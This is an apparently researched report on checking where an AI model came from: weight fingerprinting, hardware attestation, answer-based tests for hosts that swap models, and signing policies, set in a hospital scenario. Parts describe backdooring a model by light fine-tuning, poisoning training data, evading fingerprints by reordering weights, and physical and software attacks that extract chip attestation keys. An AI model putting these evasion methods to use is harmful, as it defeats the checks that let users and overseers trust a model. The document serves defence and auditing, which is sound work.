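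In April 2026 Cisco released the Model Provenance Kit, a free program that compares two models or searches for a model's relatives among about 150 known base models. It works in two stages. The first compares the models' designs, using their configuration files. If the designs don't settle the question, the second stage takes five measurements from the weights:

- how the model's internal representations of words relate to one another
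- how large those representations are
- the values in the small layers that keep signals within a steady range
- how the overall size of the weights varies from layer to layer
- how closely a sample of weights in matching layers agrees

The program combines these measurements into a score between 0 and 1.

Cisco tested the kit on 55 pairs of related models and 56 pairs of unrelated ones, counting scores of 0.70 or higher as matches. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* gives the accuracy as 96.4%, with four pairs misclassified. Of the matches the kit reported, 98.1% were correct, and it found 94.6% of the related pairs, which works out to one false match and three missed related pairs. The kit identified all the ordinary fine-tuned and quantized copies. Cisco attributes the errors to extreme alterations, such as distilling a 12-layer model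 into a four-layer one.

These figures probably overstate how well the kit works. According to the documentation for Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit*, Cisco used a set of 111 pairs to decide how much weight to give each measurement. If the figures come from the same 111 pairs, as the matching number suggests, the kit may do worse on other models.

The first stage is a bigger concern for the hospital because the kit reports a "Confirmed Match" if two models have matching designs, without using the weights. Someone could train an unrelated model with Heron's exact design, and the kit would confirm it as a relative. This conflicts with Cisco's own *Constitution*, under which a shared design is not evidence of descent. The hospital should use the separate score based on weights alone, as Chang and colleagues did in their later study.

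Bin Adil and Aamir's program, modelDNA, reads 100 to 300 MB of a model instead of all roughly 15 GB. In a test on 13 models with documented parents, it picked the right parent each time, and it found no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs. A four-bit copy of a Mistral model scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

The program can also estimate the proportions of a merge, because it samples the same positions in every model. If a weight is 2 in one parent, 4 in the other and 2.6 in the merge, the first parent's share is 70%. With about 500,000 such positions, modelDNA estimated the shares in one three-way merge as 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, compared with the publisher's stated 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. But the user has to supply the list of possible parents. When the true parent of another model was missing from the list, the program gave a grandparent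 a share of 0.44, a figure that was not in any recipe.

### Why similarity is weaker evidence than a signature

For the hospital, a fingerprint's main weakness is that it is designed to tolerate small changes, whereas a signed hash would expose a change to a single bit. Smallweights could plant a backdoor with light fine-tuning, and the result would still look like a close relative of Heron. At four bits or fewer, modelDNA can't reliably distinguish a plain quantized copy from a lightly fine-tuned one.

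A high score also doesn't show which model came first, or whether both came from a third. Chang and colleagues call a fingerprint a "detection signal" and don't accept it alone as proof of descent. They tested the kit on NVIDIA's Nemotron models, some of which NVIDIA built from Qwen weights. On average, Qwen models made up 20.9% of the 15 models most similar to each Qwen-based Nemotron model, compared with 12.0% of the whole catalogue. For Nemotron models built from Meta's Llama weights, the Qwen share was zero. The pattern agrees with NVIDIA's documentation, but it is an average over groups and wouldn't settle a dispute about one model.

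In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B on one measurement of the weights. Unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied deriving its model from Qwen. The group's analysis then disappeared from the web, and Bin Adil and Aamir report that no neutral party could rerun it.

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can also interfere with the measurements. A model's weights can be reordered without changing its answers, and *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that this lowers the score when a program compares weights position by position. Several other kinds of fingerprint remained stable. *AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026) describes a fingerprint that undoes such reordering before comparing models, and it correctly classified all 60 related and all 90 unrelated model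 pairs. More elaborate attacks have defeated fingerprints that researchers had believed robust. Weight comparison also can't detect ordinary distillation, because the student model never receives the teacher's weights.

Fingerprints are more useful for finding models to investigate than for approving them. After withdrawing Heron 1.0, Northfield could scan popular models for close relatives with no declared parent, and might find c08… this way. It could then ask Smallweights for the recipe and importance matrix and try to rebuild the file.

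## Can trusted hardware vouch for a training run or a host?

Somebody can rebuild Smallweights' file and compare hashes, but nobody can do the same for Heron's training run or for an answer that Quayside sent last week. The only record of either comes from a computer whose owner may have reason to falsify it. Trusted hardware puts the signing key inside a chip, where the owner is not supposed to be able to reach it.

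### How hardware attestation works

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area of a processor. The processor encrypts the memory of whatever runs there and blocks access by the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and by administrators. The main designs for servers, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, isolate a whole virtual machine (a computer simulated in software). According to *πCreds* (2026), ordinary programs can therefore run in them without changes.

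If Quayside ran its model in a TEE, the hospital could check the software from a distance:

1. When the TEE starts, the chip hashes the code that it loads. This hash is the measurement.
2. The hospital sends a challenge, a random number that it has never used before.
3. The chip signs the measurement together with the challenge, using a key that traces back to a secret the manufacturer put in the chip.
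4. The hospital checks the signature and follows the certificates from the chip's key up to the manufacturer's root certificate.
5. The hospital confirms that the statement contains its challenge, and compares the measurement with the one it expects.

The challenge stops Quayside from replaying a statement it obtained before it changed the software. The comparison in the last step is hard because a measurement is only a hash. The hospital needs the expected value from somebody who has read the code and built it, and that shouldn't be Quayside.

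A measurement also normally covers the program but not the weights, which the program loads later. The program must therefore itself hash c08… and add the result to the signed statement. The hospital can trust that hash only because the measurement shows which program computed it.

Large models run mostly on GPUs, so an attestation from the processor alone isn't enough. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a current system in which the verifier receives one attestation from the Intel processor and another from the NVIDIA GPU. The GPU releases its session keys only after the chain of attestations passes verification. The system also encrypts the connections between the processor and the GPUs, and between GPUs.

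### Attesting a training run

Attestation could narrow the gap between a signed data record and the data used in training. If the measured training program read only files that it had hashed itself, Northfield's 250 poisoned documents would either appear in the signed record or never reach the model.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a prototype from Intel Labs that works roughly this way. A small program runs beside each stage of the work, from data preparation to deployment. It checks the TEE before the stage begins, hashes everything that goes in and comes out, and at the end signs a record with a key generated inside the TEE. Each record contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can follow the chain backwards. The records go into a modified version of Rekor, Sigstore's log, which accepts only records with valid signatures and attestations.

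The researchers tested Atlas on two fine-tuning jobs, one with BERT, an older language model, and one with versions of BGE reranker built on models of about 2 billion parameters. BGE reranker sorts search results by relevance. Atlas added less than 8% to training time in every test, mostly from generating the records. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, and storing earlier results cut it by up to half.

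Spoczynski and colleagues call these measurements preliminary, and we can infer little from them about a model like Heron. The prototype attests an Intel processor, and the paper lists GPU attestation as an open problem. Atlas protects data on its way to and from the GPU, but most of the calculation in a large training run happens on the GPU.

An earlier proof of concept called AICert, from the AI safety organisation Future of Life Institute and the company Mithril Security, does cover training on GPUs. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes how it relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in most servers. When the machine starts, the TPM records hashes of its firmware and main system files. A single certificate then ties the training code and data to the finished weights. A TPM doesn't isolate the training job's memory as a TEE does,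 so it gives less protection against an administrator who interferes during the run.

AICert works only for fine-tuning, on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with data that is publicly available online. No third party has audited it. Aguirre and Millet write that a verifier can confirm that the fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, but they also list detecting poisoned data as future work. Only the second statement is accurate, because AICert can show that Northfield used a particular file but not whether the file is harmless. Atlas has the same limit, because it records whatever data and starting weights go in, poisoned or not.

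The verifier also has to trust the measured code. Northfield could write a training program that contains the 250 documents in its own source, or one that fetches extra text from the internet during the run. Somebody would have to read the program to notice, because the measurement would match it exactly and comparing hashes would reveal nothing wrong.

The verifier also has to trust the chip maker. Atlas assumes that the hardware works correctly and has no known flaws, and it excludes attacks by people with physical access to the machine.

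### Which model is answering?

The hospital can download Heron from a registry and check Northfield's signature on every file, but those checks don't cover the computer that answers its questions. The hospital receives only text from Quayside, which could charge for Heron while running a smaller model, or switch to a cheaper one at busy times.

A zero-knowledge proof could show that a particular set of weights produced an answer without requiring trust in a chip, but it would be far too slow. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a system that takes about 44 minutes to prove a single token from a model with 7 billion parameters. Trusted hardware is therefore more practical.

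#### The Weight Custody Manifest

The Weight Custody Manifest, an open specification that the company OPAQUE released in September 2026, controls which software can decrypt a model. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, written by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, explains the procedure. Suppose Northfield keeps its next model, Heron 2, confidential but lets Quayside host it:

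1. Northfield encrypts the weights and writes a manifest that identifies them and lists the measurements of approved serving software. Northfield signs the manifest, and so does the custodian, the party that runs the key-release service.
2. Quayside's TEE asks the key-release service for a challenge that it can use only once.
3. The TEE returns an attestation that covers the challenge, the measurement and a temporary public key. If the manifest requires a GPU, the TEE also sends evidence about the GPU.
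4. The service checks the certificates, the challenge and the measurement, and whether anyone has revoked the approval. If everything is in order, it encrypts the model's key so that only the holder of the temporary key can read it.

The temporary key prevents Quayside from passing off another machine's attestation as its own, because Quayside couldn't decrypt the model key it received. The TEE must also renew its permission at set intervals. If it doesn't, it must stop serving the model and erase the key.

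In a small example Siddique ran, the service released the key for an approved measurement and refused it for a changed one. But the example used made-up attestations and a placeholder key, with no TEE or model.

Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* reports that all 91 checks in the public test suite pass, but that they use synthetic certificates and leave out the cryptographic checks on GPUs. Passing them shows that the reference software follows its own rules but doesn't establish that the scheme works on real chips. OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. Anyone who installs the public version would have to repeat such a test on their own machines.

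An approved measurement doesn't make the software safe either. As the Agentic AI Foundation article points out, approved software with a function for exporting the weights still has that function inside a TEE.

The larger problem for the hospital is that the manifest protects Northfield. It restricts where Heron 2 can run but doesn't force Quayside to use Heron 2 for the hospital's questions. Quayside could obtain the key and run Heron 2 in a TEE, but answer most customers with a cheaper model. The manifest doesn't restrict where the original Heron can run, because anyone can download its weights without a key.

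#### Signing each answer

To know which model answered, the hospital needs a signature on the answer itself. Sharif's draft standard describes one way to provide it. Quayside creates a signing key for each running copy of the model and publishes a deployment record that contains the public key, the hash of the weights and a hardware attestation. It then uses that key to sign every answer together with the hash of the question, the hash of the weights, the time and a number that it never reuses.

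The hospital gets the public key from Quayside's website and checks the signature. It rejects any answer that reuses a number or is more than about five minutes old. If the signature is good, Quayside can't later deny that it gave this answer to this question.

The signature is much weaker evidence that c08… produced the answer. Quayside's software fills in the hash of the weights, and could fill in c08… no matter which model it ran. The hardware attestation in the deployment record could prevent this if it showed that the signing key never leaves a TEE, and that the code inside signs only answers it has computed from weights it has hashed. But Sharif doesn't require the key to be in a TEE, and the draft's verification procedures don't include checking the attestation.

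Old answers could become hard to check. Quayside should replace its signing key at least monthly and remove the old public key from its website after about 30 more days, although it keeps a copy in its archive. A hospital that may need to prove something years later should therefore save the public key with the answer.

The IETF hasn't adopted the draft, which expired on 2 October 2026, and no newer version seems to have followed. A separate individual draft posted by the IETF (2026), AIR v1, remains current until 6 January 2027. It describes a receipt that links a model, its input and output, and the state of the machine. According to the IETF copy of its second revision, the receipt works with two kinds of TEE, Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and Intel TDX, and leaves out GPU attestation. This is a serious omission for a model that runs on GPUs.

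### Attacks on the chips

All of these schemes fail if somebody gets the attestation key out of the chip. In 2025, researchers showed three times that a person with access to the machine can break its protection by inserting a device between the memory and the motherboard:

- **Battering RAM:** This attack gave access to memory that Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP were supposed to protect. (SGX is an older Intel design that isolates a single program.) KU Leuven, whose researchers developed it with colleagues in Britain, puts the cost of the device at less than 50 euros.
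- **WireTap:** Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University exposed attestation keys from SGX. The equipment cost about $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025).
- **TEE.fail:** Much of the WireTap team then extended the work to newer servers with DDR5 memory. The Hacker News (2025) reports that they extracted keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, in some cases secret attestation keys from fully updated machines. With the stolen keys, they could also run AI workloads outside any TEE while appearing to use NVIDIA's GPU protection.

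The chip makers don't dispute the results, but they consider physical attacks outside the scope of their products' protections. Intel said it would not issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, for either of the first two attacks. It said a feature of some newer processors adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel kept the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD plans no fixes either, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and an earlier bulletin, *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, notes that the threat models for this technology have always excluded physical attacks.

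That exclusion is reasonable for a company that rents a server from a large cloud provider and trusts the provider to guard the building. It is much less reasonable when a customer wants protection from a host such as Quayside, which may own the server and would save money by cheating.

#### Why a stolen key is hard to notice

Suppose Quayside extracts the attestation key from one of its servers. When the hospital sends a fresh challenge, Quayside writes a statement containing the challenge and the measurement of the approved software, and signs it with the stolen key. The signature verifies because the key is genuine. The certificates lead to the chip maker because the maker did certify this chip. The measurement matches because Quayside copied it from the hospital's policy. Every check passes, even if the approved software isn't running anywhere.

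*πCreds* concludes that extracting a key in this way completely invalidates the guarantees of attestation. A verifier who accepts any genuine chip will accept statements signed with that one key, whichever computer they come from. The chip maker can revoke the key only after it learns of the theft, which a successful attestation does not reveal.

Software updates don't remove the underlying weakness. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces the Battering RAM and TEE.fail attacks to the way processors encrypt memory, and considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. It proposes that an organisation endorse the machines, so that the verifier can hold that organisation responsible for their physical security. Intel similarly advises verifiers to find out who controls a machine. The owner can show this by identifying which certificates belong to its machines.

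Such an endorsement helps the hospital only if it comes from someone other than Quayside. If Quayside rents its servers, the cloud provider could confirm that the servers are in its building and that Quayside's staff can't open them. The hospital would then be trusting the cloud provider as well as the chip.

#### Attacks that need no physical access

Physical security doesn't stop some more recent attacks on AMD's chips. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracted the root secret behind the attestation key from EPYC Milan server processors. AMD's chips derive their attestation keys from this secret and the firmware version. Someone who has the secret can therefore calculate the key for a fully updated machine, which makes it hard for a verifier to defend against the attack by requiring updates.

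Another attack, Fabricked, works without a stolen key. Tom's Hardware reports that it lets a malicious cloud host read and change the protected memory of a customer's virtual machine on AMD's EPYC platforms and forge the machine's attestation reports. The attack worked every time in the researchers' tests and required no code inside the customer's machine. Quayside would be in the host's position if it ran its own servers.

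### Testing the answers instead

The hospital can avoid relying on the chip by comparing Quayside's answers with those of a copy it trusts. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collected answers to the same prompts from a host and a reference copy, then tested whether both sets could have come from the same source. The test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time with an average of ten answers per prompt. When they tried it on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights.

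A difference doesn't prove fraud, because a host might have quantized the model or changed its settings. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Real Money, Fake Models*, a study of "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. They found 17 such services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 model offerings from three of the services with a tool that identifies models by their style of answering. Eleven failed the identity check, and another three deviated substantially from the official model.

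Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% on a medical exam through Google's service, but the model advertised under that name scored about 37% through each of the three resellers. Zhang and colleagues say that even a match with a different model supports, but doesn't prove, substitution. Such a match also doesn't show that the seller intended to deceive anyone.

#### Finding a few substituted answers

Replacing every answer is fairly easy to detect, so a careful host might replace only one in ten. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for this case. It requires the weights of the claimed model:

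1. The auditor sends 200 ordinary prompts and feeds each answer through its own copy of the model.
2. For each token, the copy gives the probability q that it would have written that token. The surprisal is −log q, which is large for an unlikely token.
3. For each answer, the auditor calculates z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation. If the copy expects a total of 40 with a standard deviation of 5, an answer with a total of 58 has a z of 3.6.
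4. The auditor adjusts the copy's temperature, the setting that controls how random its choices are, until the scores centre on zero. This compensates for honest hosts that use different settings.
5. The auditor counts the answers that still have a z above 3, and flags the host if there are too many.

The researchers set the limit by running the genuine model under 16 to 19 configurations that an honest host might use. The limit was between five and eight answers out of 200.

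They tested 26 apparently honest services offering Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B or Google's Gemma-4-31B. They also simulated dishonest hosts by mixing genuine answers with another model's. For each model, the table shows the results when one closely related substitute supplied 10% of the answers. Short answers had up to 30 tokens and long ones up to 400.

| Claimed model and answer length | Substitute | Dishonest hosts detected | Highest false-alarm rate for an honest service |
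|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, short | Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version | 33% | 3.5% |
| Qwen, long | Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version | 69% | 0.2% |
| Gemma, short | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a cheaper relative | 89% | 0.3% |
| Gemma, long | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a cheaper relative | 100% | 6.9% |

With 400 prompts, the detection rates for Qwen rose to 62% and 93%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a substitute from another company, was easier to detect, and 200 prompts were enough almost every time. A 200-prompt audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on a GPU. On the short answers, Mei and colleagues also tried adapted versions of Gao and colleagues' test and a later rank-based test. Neither detected any of the 10% substitutions after they allowed for the same range of honest settings.

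When the previous version of Qwen came from its developer's own platform instead of another provider, the test almost never detected it in long answers, even when it supplied a quarter of them. The result can therefore depend on how somebody runs the substitute as well as on which model it is. The test can also wrongly flag an honest host. One service openly adds its own instructions to every request, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

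#### Testing closed models

Nobody outside the developer has the weights of a closed model, so an auditor needs a test that uses only the model's text output. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that works because models are bad at choosing at random. When asked to pick a number or a colour, a model gives some answers more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. The auditor asks the developer's official service five such questions 1,000 times each and stores the results. The auditor then asks the suspect service each question 50 times and compares how often each answer appears in the two sets.

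The researchers tried all 240 possible substitutions among 16 models. For the four models they examined in detail, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time, including when the host was honest. An audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.

The same data can give an estimate of how many requests a host diverts. Suppose the genuine model picks the number 7 in 60% of its answers and the substitute does so in 20%. If the host's answers contain a 7 in 50% of cases, then

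0.50 = (1 − p) × 0.60 + p × 0.20

and the diverted share p is 25%. Miao and colleagues tested this only in simulations. When half the answers came from the substitute, the estimate was typically off by about six percentage points with 50 answers per question, and by three with 200.

Harmless changes cause more trouble for this test. A host that asked DeepSeek Flash to write in lowercase or in a certain format failed at least 99% of audits, although it was serving the right model. The five questions are also easy to recognise, so a dishonest host could send them to the genuine model and everything else to the cheap one. API-TAIL's ordinary prompts are harder to recognise, and would be harder still if the hospital used questions like those its staff ask.

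#### Quantized copies and random checks

Quayside openly runs a quantized copy. Mei and colleagues count some quantized versions as honest configurations, so their test tolerates them. Services that advertised 4-bit weights nearly always passed with short answers. With long answers from Gemma, the test flagged these services in 2% to 53% of audits.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that the chance of detecting lower precision depends on the model and on the prompt. It gives the number of requests an auditor needs as

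ln(1/δ) / (ε × q)

where ε is the share of requests that the host diverts, q is the chance that a diverted answer gives itself away, and δ is the risk of missing the fraud. For a host that diverts 10% of requests, an auditor who accepts a 5% risk needs about 100 requests if q is 30%, and about 500 if q is 6%.

Karvonen and colleagues let the auditor learn much more from each answer by removing most of the randomness. A model usually chooses its next token using random numbers, which a computer generates from a starting value called a seed. If the host and the auditor use the same seed, their copies of the model should choose the same token almost every time. In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched when the host was honest, and the rest differed because of small rounding differences between machines. The auditor scores each mismatch by how strongly its own copy preferred a different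 token, then averages the scores.

With about 300 tokens, this method distinguished 4-bit copies from the full-precision model almost perfectly. Detecting smaller changes, such as storing the model's intermediate results at lower precision, usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. If the host and auditor used different types of GPU, the method could miss very small changes in one of the three models tested.

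The hospital doesn't need Quayside to share a seed if it can set the temperature to zero, because the model then always picks the most likely token. The hospital could download c08… and replay Quayside's answers on its own machine, which would probably reveal a switch to a different model. But Karvonen and colleagues compared 4-bit copies with full-precision ones, not with each other, so it isn't clear how well the method would distinguish c08… from a doctored copy of the same size.

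A host can also evade any test it sees coming, so it helps to wait until the host has answered requests before choosing which to check. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes checking a small random share of requests this way, with a method that verifies the host's calculation. Even if each check has only a 1% chance of exposing a dishonest answer, 500 checks have about a 99.3% chance of exposing at least one.

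An honest host would have less than a 0.5% risk of being falsely accused over the same 500 checks, if the paper is right that the risk per check is below 1 in 100,000. The researchers extrapolated that figure from a few thousand honest requests, none of which caused a false alarm. The hospital would have to keep checking, because Quayside could switch models after passing a check.

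## Who checks model provenance, and what do they check?

Signatures and logs protect the hospital only if somebody checks them, and tests of a host's answers protect it only if somebody runs them. More producers now sign their models, but nobody seems to have counted how many users check the signatures.

### How much is signed?

NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in NGC since March 2025 and marks them with a "Signed" badge. A screenshot in NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* shows the badge on a page for Meta's Llama 3.1. That signature can show that NVIDIA published the files, but not that they match the ones Meta released. IBM has signed its Granite models since at least October 2025, when it released Granite 4.0 (Crouse, 2025, *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI*).

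The figure of under 2% for Hugging Face comes from studies in 2023 and 2024, and no newer count seems to exist. It covers the signing of individual changes to a model's files, and a model's history can mix signed and unsigned changes. In *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024) found that only 20.2% of the signatures on Hugging Face were good. The share was 50.2% on the Python Package Index, 68.5% on Maven Central (the main registry for Java) and 100% on Docker Hub, which distributes software packaged with everything it needs to run. A signature could fail because, for example, its key had expired or the researchers couldn't find the public key.

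The registries' own policies seemed to affect signing most. Maven Central requires signatures and almost every package there has one, while Docker Hub provides a dedicated signing tool and had no bad signatures. News of major attacks had no visible effect on how many people signed. The comparison is limited evidence about cause because it covers only four registries, which also differ in other ways, but it suggests that Hugging Face could do more to improve signing than another well-publicised attack would.

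Mockus found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion code changes in ordinary software. This percentage mostly reflects how often people use a platform that signs for them, because two platform-owned keys account for 95.9% of all links between authors and keys. Certificate-based signatures, including Sigstore's, make up only 0.02% of the signed changes. The 17.59% also counts changes to source code, so it is weak evidence of how many finished models have signatures.

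None of these figures measures how often users check signatures. A check runs on the user's machine, usually without a network connection, and leaves no public trace. NVIDIA could estimate an upper limit, because users need a separate command to download a model's signature. If people downloaded a model 10,000 times and its signature 300 times, at most about 3% of the downloads could have led to a check. No such figures seem to be public.

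### What should a check include?

The hospital needs to decide whose signature it expects, and the producers' instructions can make this harder. NVIDIA, for example, tells users to download its certificate from NGC, the same service that supplies the models. An intruder who controlled NGC could replace both, so the hospital should confirm the certificate through another channel.

To verify IBM's Granite 4.2 and earlier, the user gives the program an expected account. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* explains that Granite 5.0 and later instead use certificates under a root owned by DigiCert, a commercial certificate authority with many customers. The verification command for these later versions doesn't specify an expected signer, so the user has to compare the certificate fingerprints it prints with three on IBM's page. An automated pipeline that checked only whether the command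 succeeded would skip this comparison.

The hospital should also specify who may build the model, and how. SLSA advises verifiers to keep a list of build platforms with the highest level at which they trust each one. A verifier who doubts a platform's claim to level 3 can treat it as level 2. The verifier should also reject any build parameter it doesn't recognise. For Heron, the hospital might expect Northfield's separate signing service and an approved version of the training code. This check is necessary, but the TanStack attack showed that it isn't enough.

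A signature should cover everything that affects the model's behaviour. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes attacks that rely on templates and other files defenders often leave unsigned. Signing the entire release and checking it whenever the model runs would prevent these attacks. The paper doesn't measure how common partial signing is.

Some of the hospital's requirements will concern the model's inputs, such as the datasets and any parent model. These inputs have inputs of their own, and SLSA points out that a verifier who followed every link would end up checking the compiler that built the compiler. The hospital therefore has to decide in advance where to stop checking.

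A provenance check needs recent information, because an outdated or withdrawn model keeps its valid signature. The policy also has to specify what happens when a piece of evidence is missing. Otherwise, an engineer with a deadline will probably decide, and will probably let the model through.

### A sample policy

Suppose the hospital stops using Quayside and plans to run Heron on its own servers. Its policy might read:

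1. Northfield's release account, as named in our contract, must have signed the original model. Smallweights may sign quantized copies but nothing else.
2. The signature must cover every file that our software loads, including the chat template.
3. Northfield's training statement must name its separate signing service and an approved version of the training code.
4. A quantized copy must name its parent by hash, and an independent rebuilder must have reproduced the copy exactly.
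5. The model, or the parent of a quantized copy, must appear on a list of approved versions that Northfield signed within the past seven days.
6. If the training statement is missing, isolate the model until the security officer decides. If any other requirement isn't met, refuse the model.
7. Repeat these checks every time a server loads the model.

The hospital considers two files. One is Heron 1.1 at full precision, and the other is Smallweights' quantized copy of Heron 1.0, which would run on a cheaper server. In this example, Northfield has published training statements for both versions and still approves of both.

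| Requirement | Heron 1.1 | Smallweights' file c08… |
|---|---|---|
| Expected signer | Met, by Northfield's release account | Met, by Smallweights' account |
| All files covered | Met | Met |
| Training statement | Met | Met, by the statement for Heron 1.0 |
| Parent and independent rebuild | Doesn't apply | Not met, because Smallweights kept no record of its build environment and nobody has reproduced the file |
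| On the current list | Met | Met, because the list includes Heron 1.0 |
| Decision | Accept | Refuse |

Both files have valid signatures from acceptable signers, so a simpler check would have accepted both.

The fourth rule would exclude most quantized models in use today, given the missing build records that Liu and Tsai found. But the hospital can simply quantize Heron 1.1 itself and test the result. It would then no longer need to trust Smallweights.

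### Enforcing the policy automatically

In March 2026 Tan and colleagues proposed a "promotion gate", a checkpoint that every outside model, dataset or software package has to pass before an organisation trains with it or deploys it. The gate works in four steps:

1. It checks the file format and disallows formats that can run code when a program loads them.
2. It verifies the signatures and attestations, if there are any.
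3. It scans the files and software packages for malicious code.
4. If the organisation has a tool that watches programs as they run, the gate can also use that tool's warnings.

The gate then allows, quarantines or blocks the item and records why. Even an approved model runs with restricted permissions and limited network access.

In one example, a team downloads an unsigned model and tokenizer from a public registry, in a file format that allows code to run during loading. The gate quarantines the files and lists possible fixes, such as converting them to a safer format or obtaining a signature. The team may also load the model in an isolated environment. If the model then tries to contact an unknown server, the gate can block it.

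Tan and colleagues have published a plan for an evaluation but no results yet. They want to test the gate on a compromised software package, a collection of malicious files from Hugging Face and models with planted backdoors. Their main score, coverage, would be the share of attack steps that trigger at least one of the gate's rules. A gate that quarantined everything would get a perfect score, so the planned count of false alarms on harmless files would be just as important, along with the delay the gate causes and the number of exceptions staff grant.

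The proposal doesn't guarantee protection against attackers who adapt to the gate, and static scans can't reliably find a subtle backdoor. The gate is also difficult to use in practice because so few models are signed. If it quarantined every unsigned model, staff would face a long queue and might start approving models without much thought. If it let unsigned models through after a clean scan, an attacker could avoid the signature check by leaving a model unsigned.

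### Maturity levels

CoSAI expects organisations to adopt signing in stages:

| Level | What the producer signs | What the hospital can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic artifact integrity | The model's files | Who signed the files and whether they have changed |
| 2. Signature chaining and lineage | Also the links to other models and components | Which parent the producer names |
| 3. Structured attestations, model provenance and policy integration | Also details of the model's development, properties and compliance | Whether those details meet the hospital's policy |

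The instructions that NVIDIA and IBM publish for users cover only level 1. The hospital's sample policy requires level 2 for the parent of a quantized copy and level 3 for the training statement, so few producers could satisfy it today. Statements at higher levels are more detailed but not necessarily more truthful.

CoSAI recognises that a company at level 3 will often receive models from partners at level 1, and wants the company to "gracefully degrade" its checks and use whatever evidence is available. This is practical, but it can help an attacker. If the hospital accepts a plain signature whenever the training statement is missing, someone can hide a bad training statement by deleting it.

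The hospital can avoid this by recording what it expects from each producer. If Northfield has promised a training statement with every release, the hospital should treat a missing one as a warning sign. If a small research group has never published one, the hospital could still accept its model but run it only on an isolated server. The hospital would have to update these expectations as producers improve, and should require a second person to approve any change that lowers them.

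### Letting one party check for many

Few hospitals have the staff to collect and assess all this evidence. They could rely on a shared checker, such as one run by a national hospital association. The checker would examine Heron once and sign its conclusion in a verification summary attestation, a format defined in SLSA's *Verification summary*. The summary contains the model's hash, the checker's name, the policy it applied and the result, "PASSED" or "FAILED". It can also include the level the model reached and a list of the attestations the checker examined.

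A hospital that receives such a summary has to do the following:

1. Verify the signature with a key it already trusts.
2. Compare the hash in the summary with the hash of its own file.
3. Confirm that the key belongs to the checker named in the summary.
4. Confirm that the summary concerns the model it meant to use.
5. Confirm that the result is "PASSED" and the level is high enough.

This takes much less work than checking the whole chain. It can also protect trade secrets, because Northfield could show its suppliers' names to the checker but not to every customer. Oracle's *Verification Summary Attestations* describes how its working tool, Macaron, issues summaries so that others can use its results or avoid repeating a resource-intensive check.

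The drawback of all 200 hospitals accepting the association's summary is that a single false "PASSED" can get a doctored model into every one of them. If each hospital did its own checks, an attacker would have to fool them one by one. The hospitals' own hash checks wouldn't help, because the summary would contain the doctored file's hash. SLSA warns that a summary gives no protection if the checker is compromised, for example by a malicious employee.

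Summaries can also go out of date. Since version 1.1 of the format, the time of the check has been optional. If the association examined Heron 1.0 in March and Northfield withdrew it in April, the March summary would still verify. Hospitals should therefore insist on a recent date. They should also require the list of attestations, which is optional too. Without it, an outsider can't easily repeat the check and discover a mistake. For its most important systems, a hospital could require summaries from two checkers that don't share staff or signing keys.

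### Bills of materials and official requirements

A software bill of materials lists the components in a piece of software. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which includes CISA and agencies from the other six member countries, published a version for AI systems in May. *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements* groups the information under seven headings: the document itself, the system as a whole, its models, its datasets, its infrastructure, its security measures and its performance indicators.

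For Heron, the list would include a hash of the model, the name of any parent model, a description of the training, and the origin and hash of each dataset. Whoever compiled the list would also sign it digitally. The guidance doesn't call for signatures on the models or datasets themselves.

Someone other than the producer can write the list. For example, a consultant could compile and sign a list for Heron without access to the weights. Under the guidance, the consultant should then mark the hash as unknown, which is honest but leaves the signed list with no cryptographic link to any file. If the hospital wants to use the list as evidence about the file on its server, it should reject a list without a hash.

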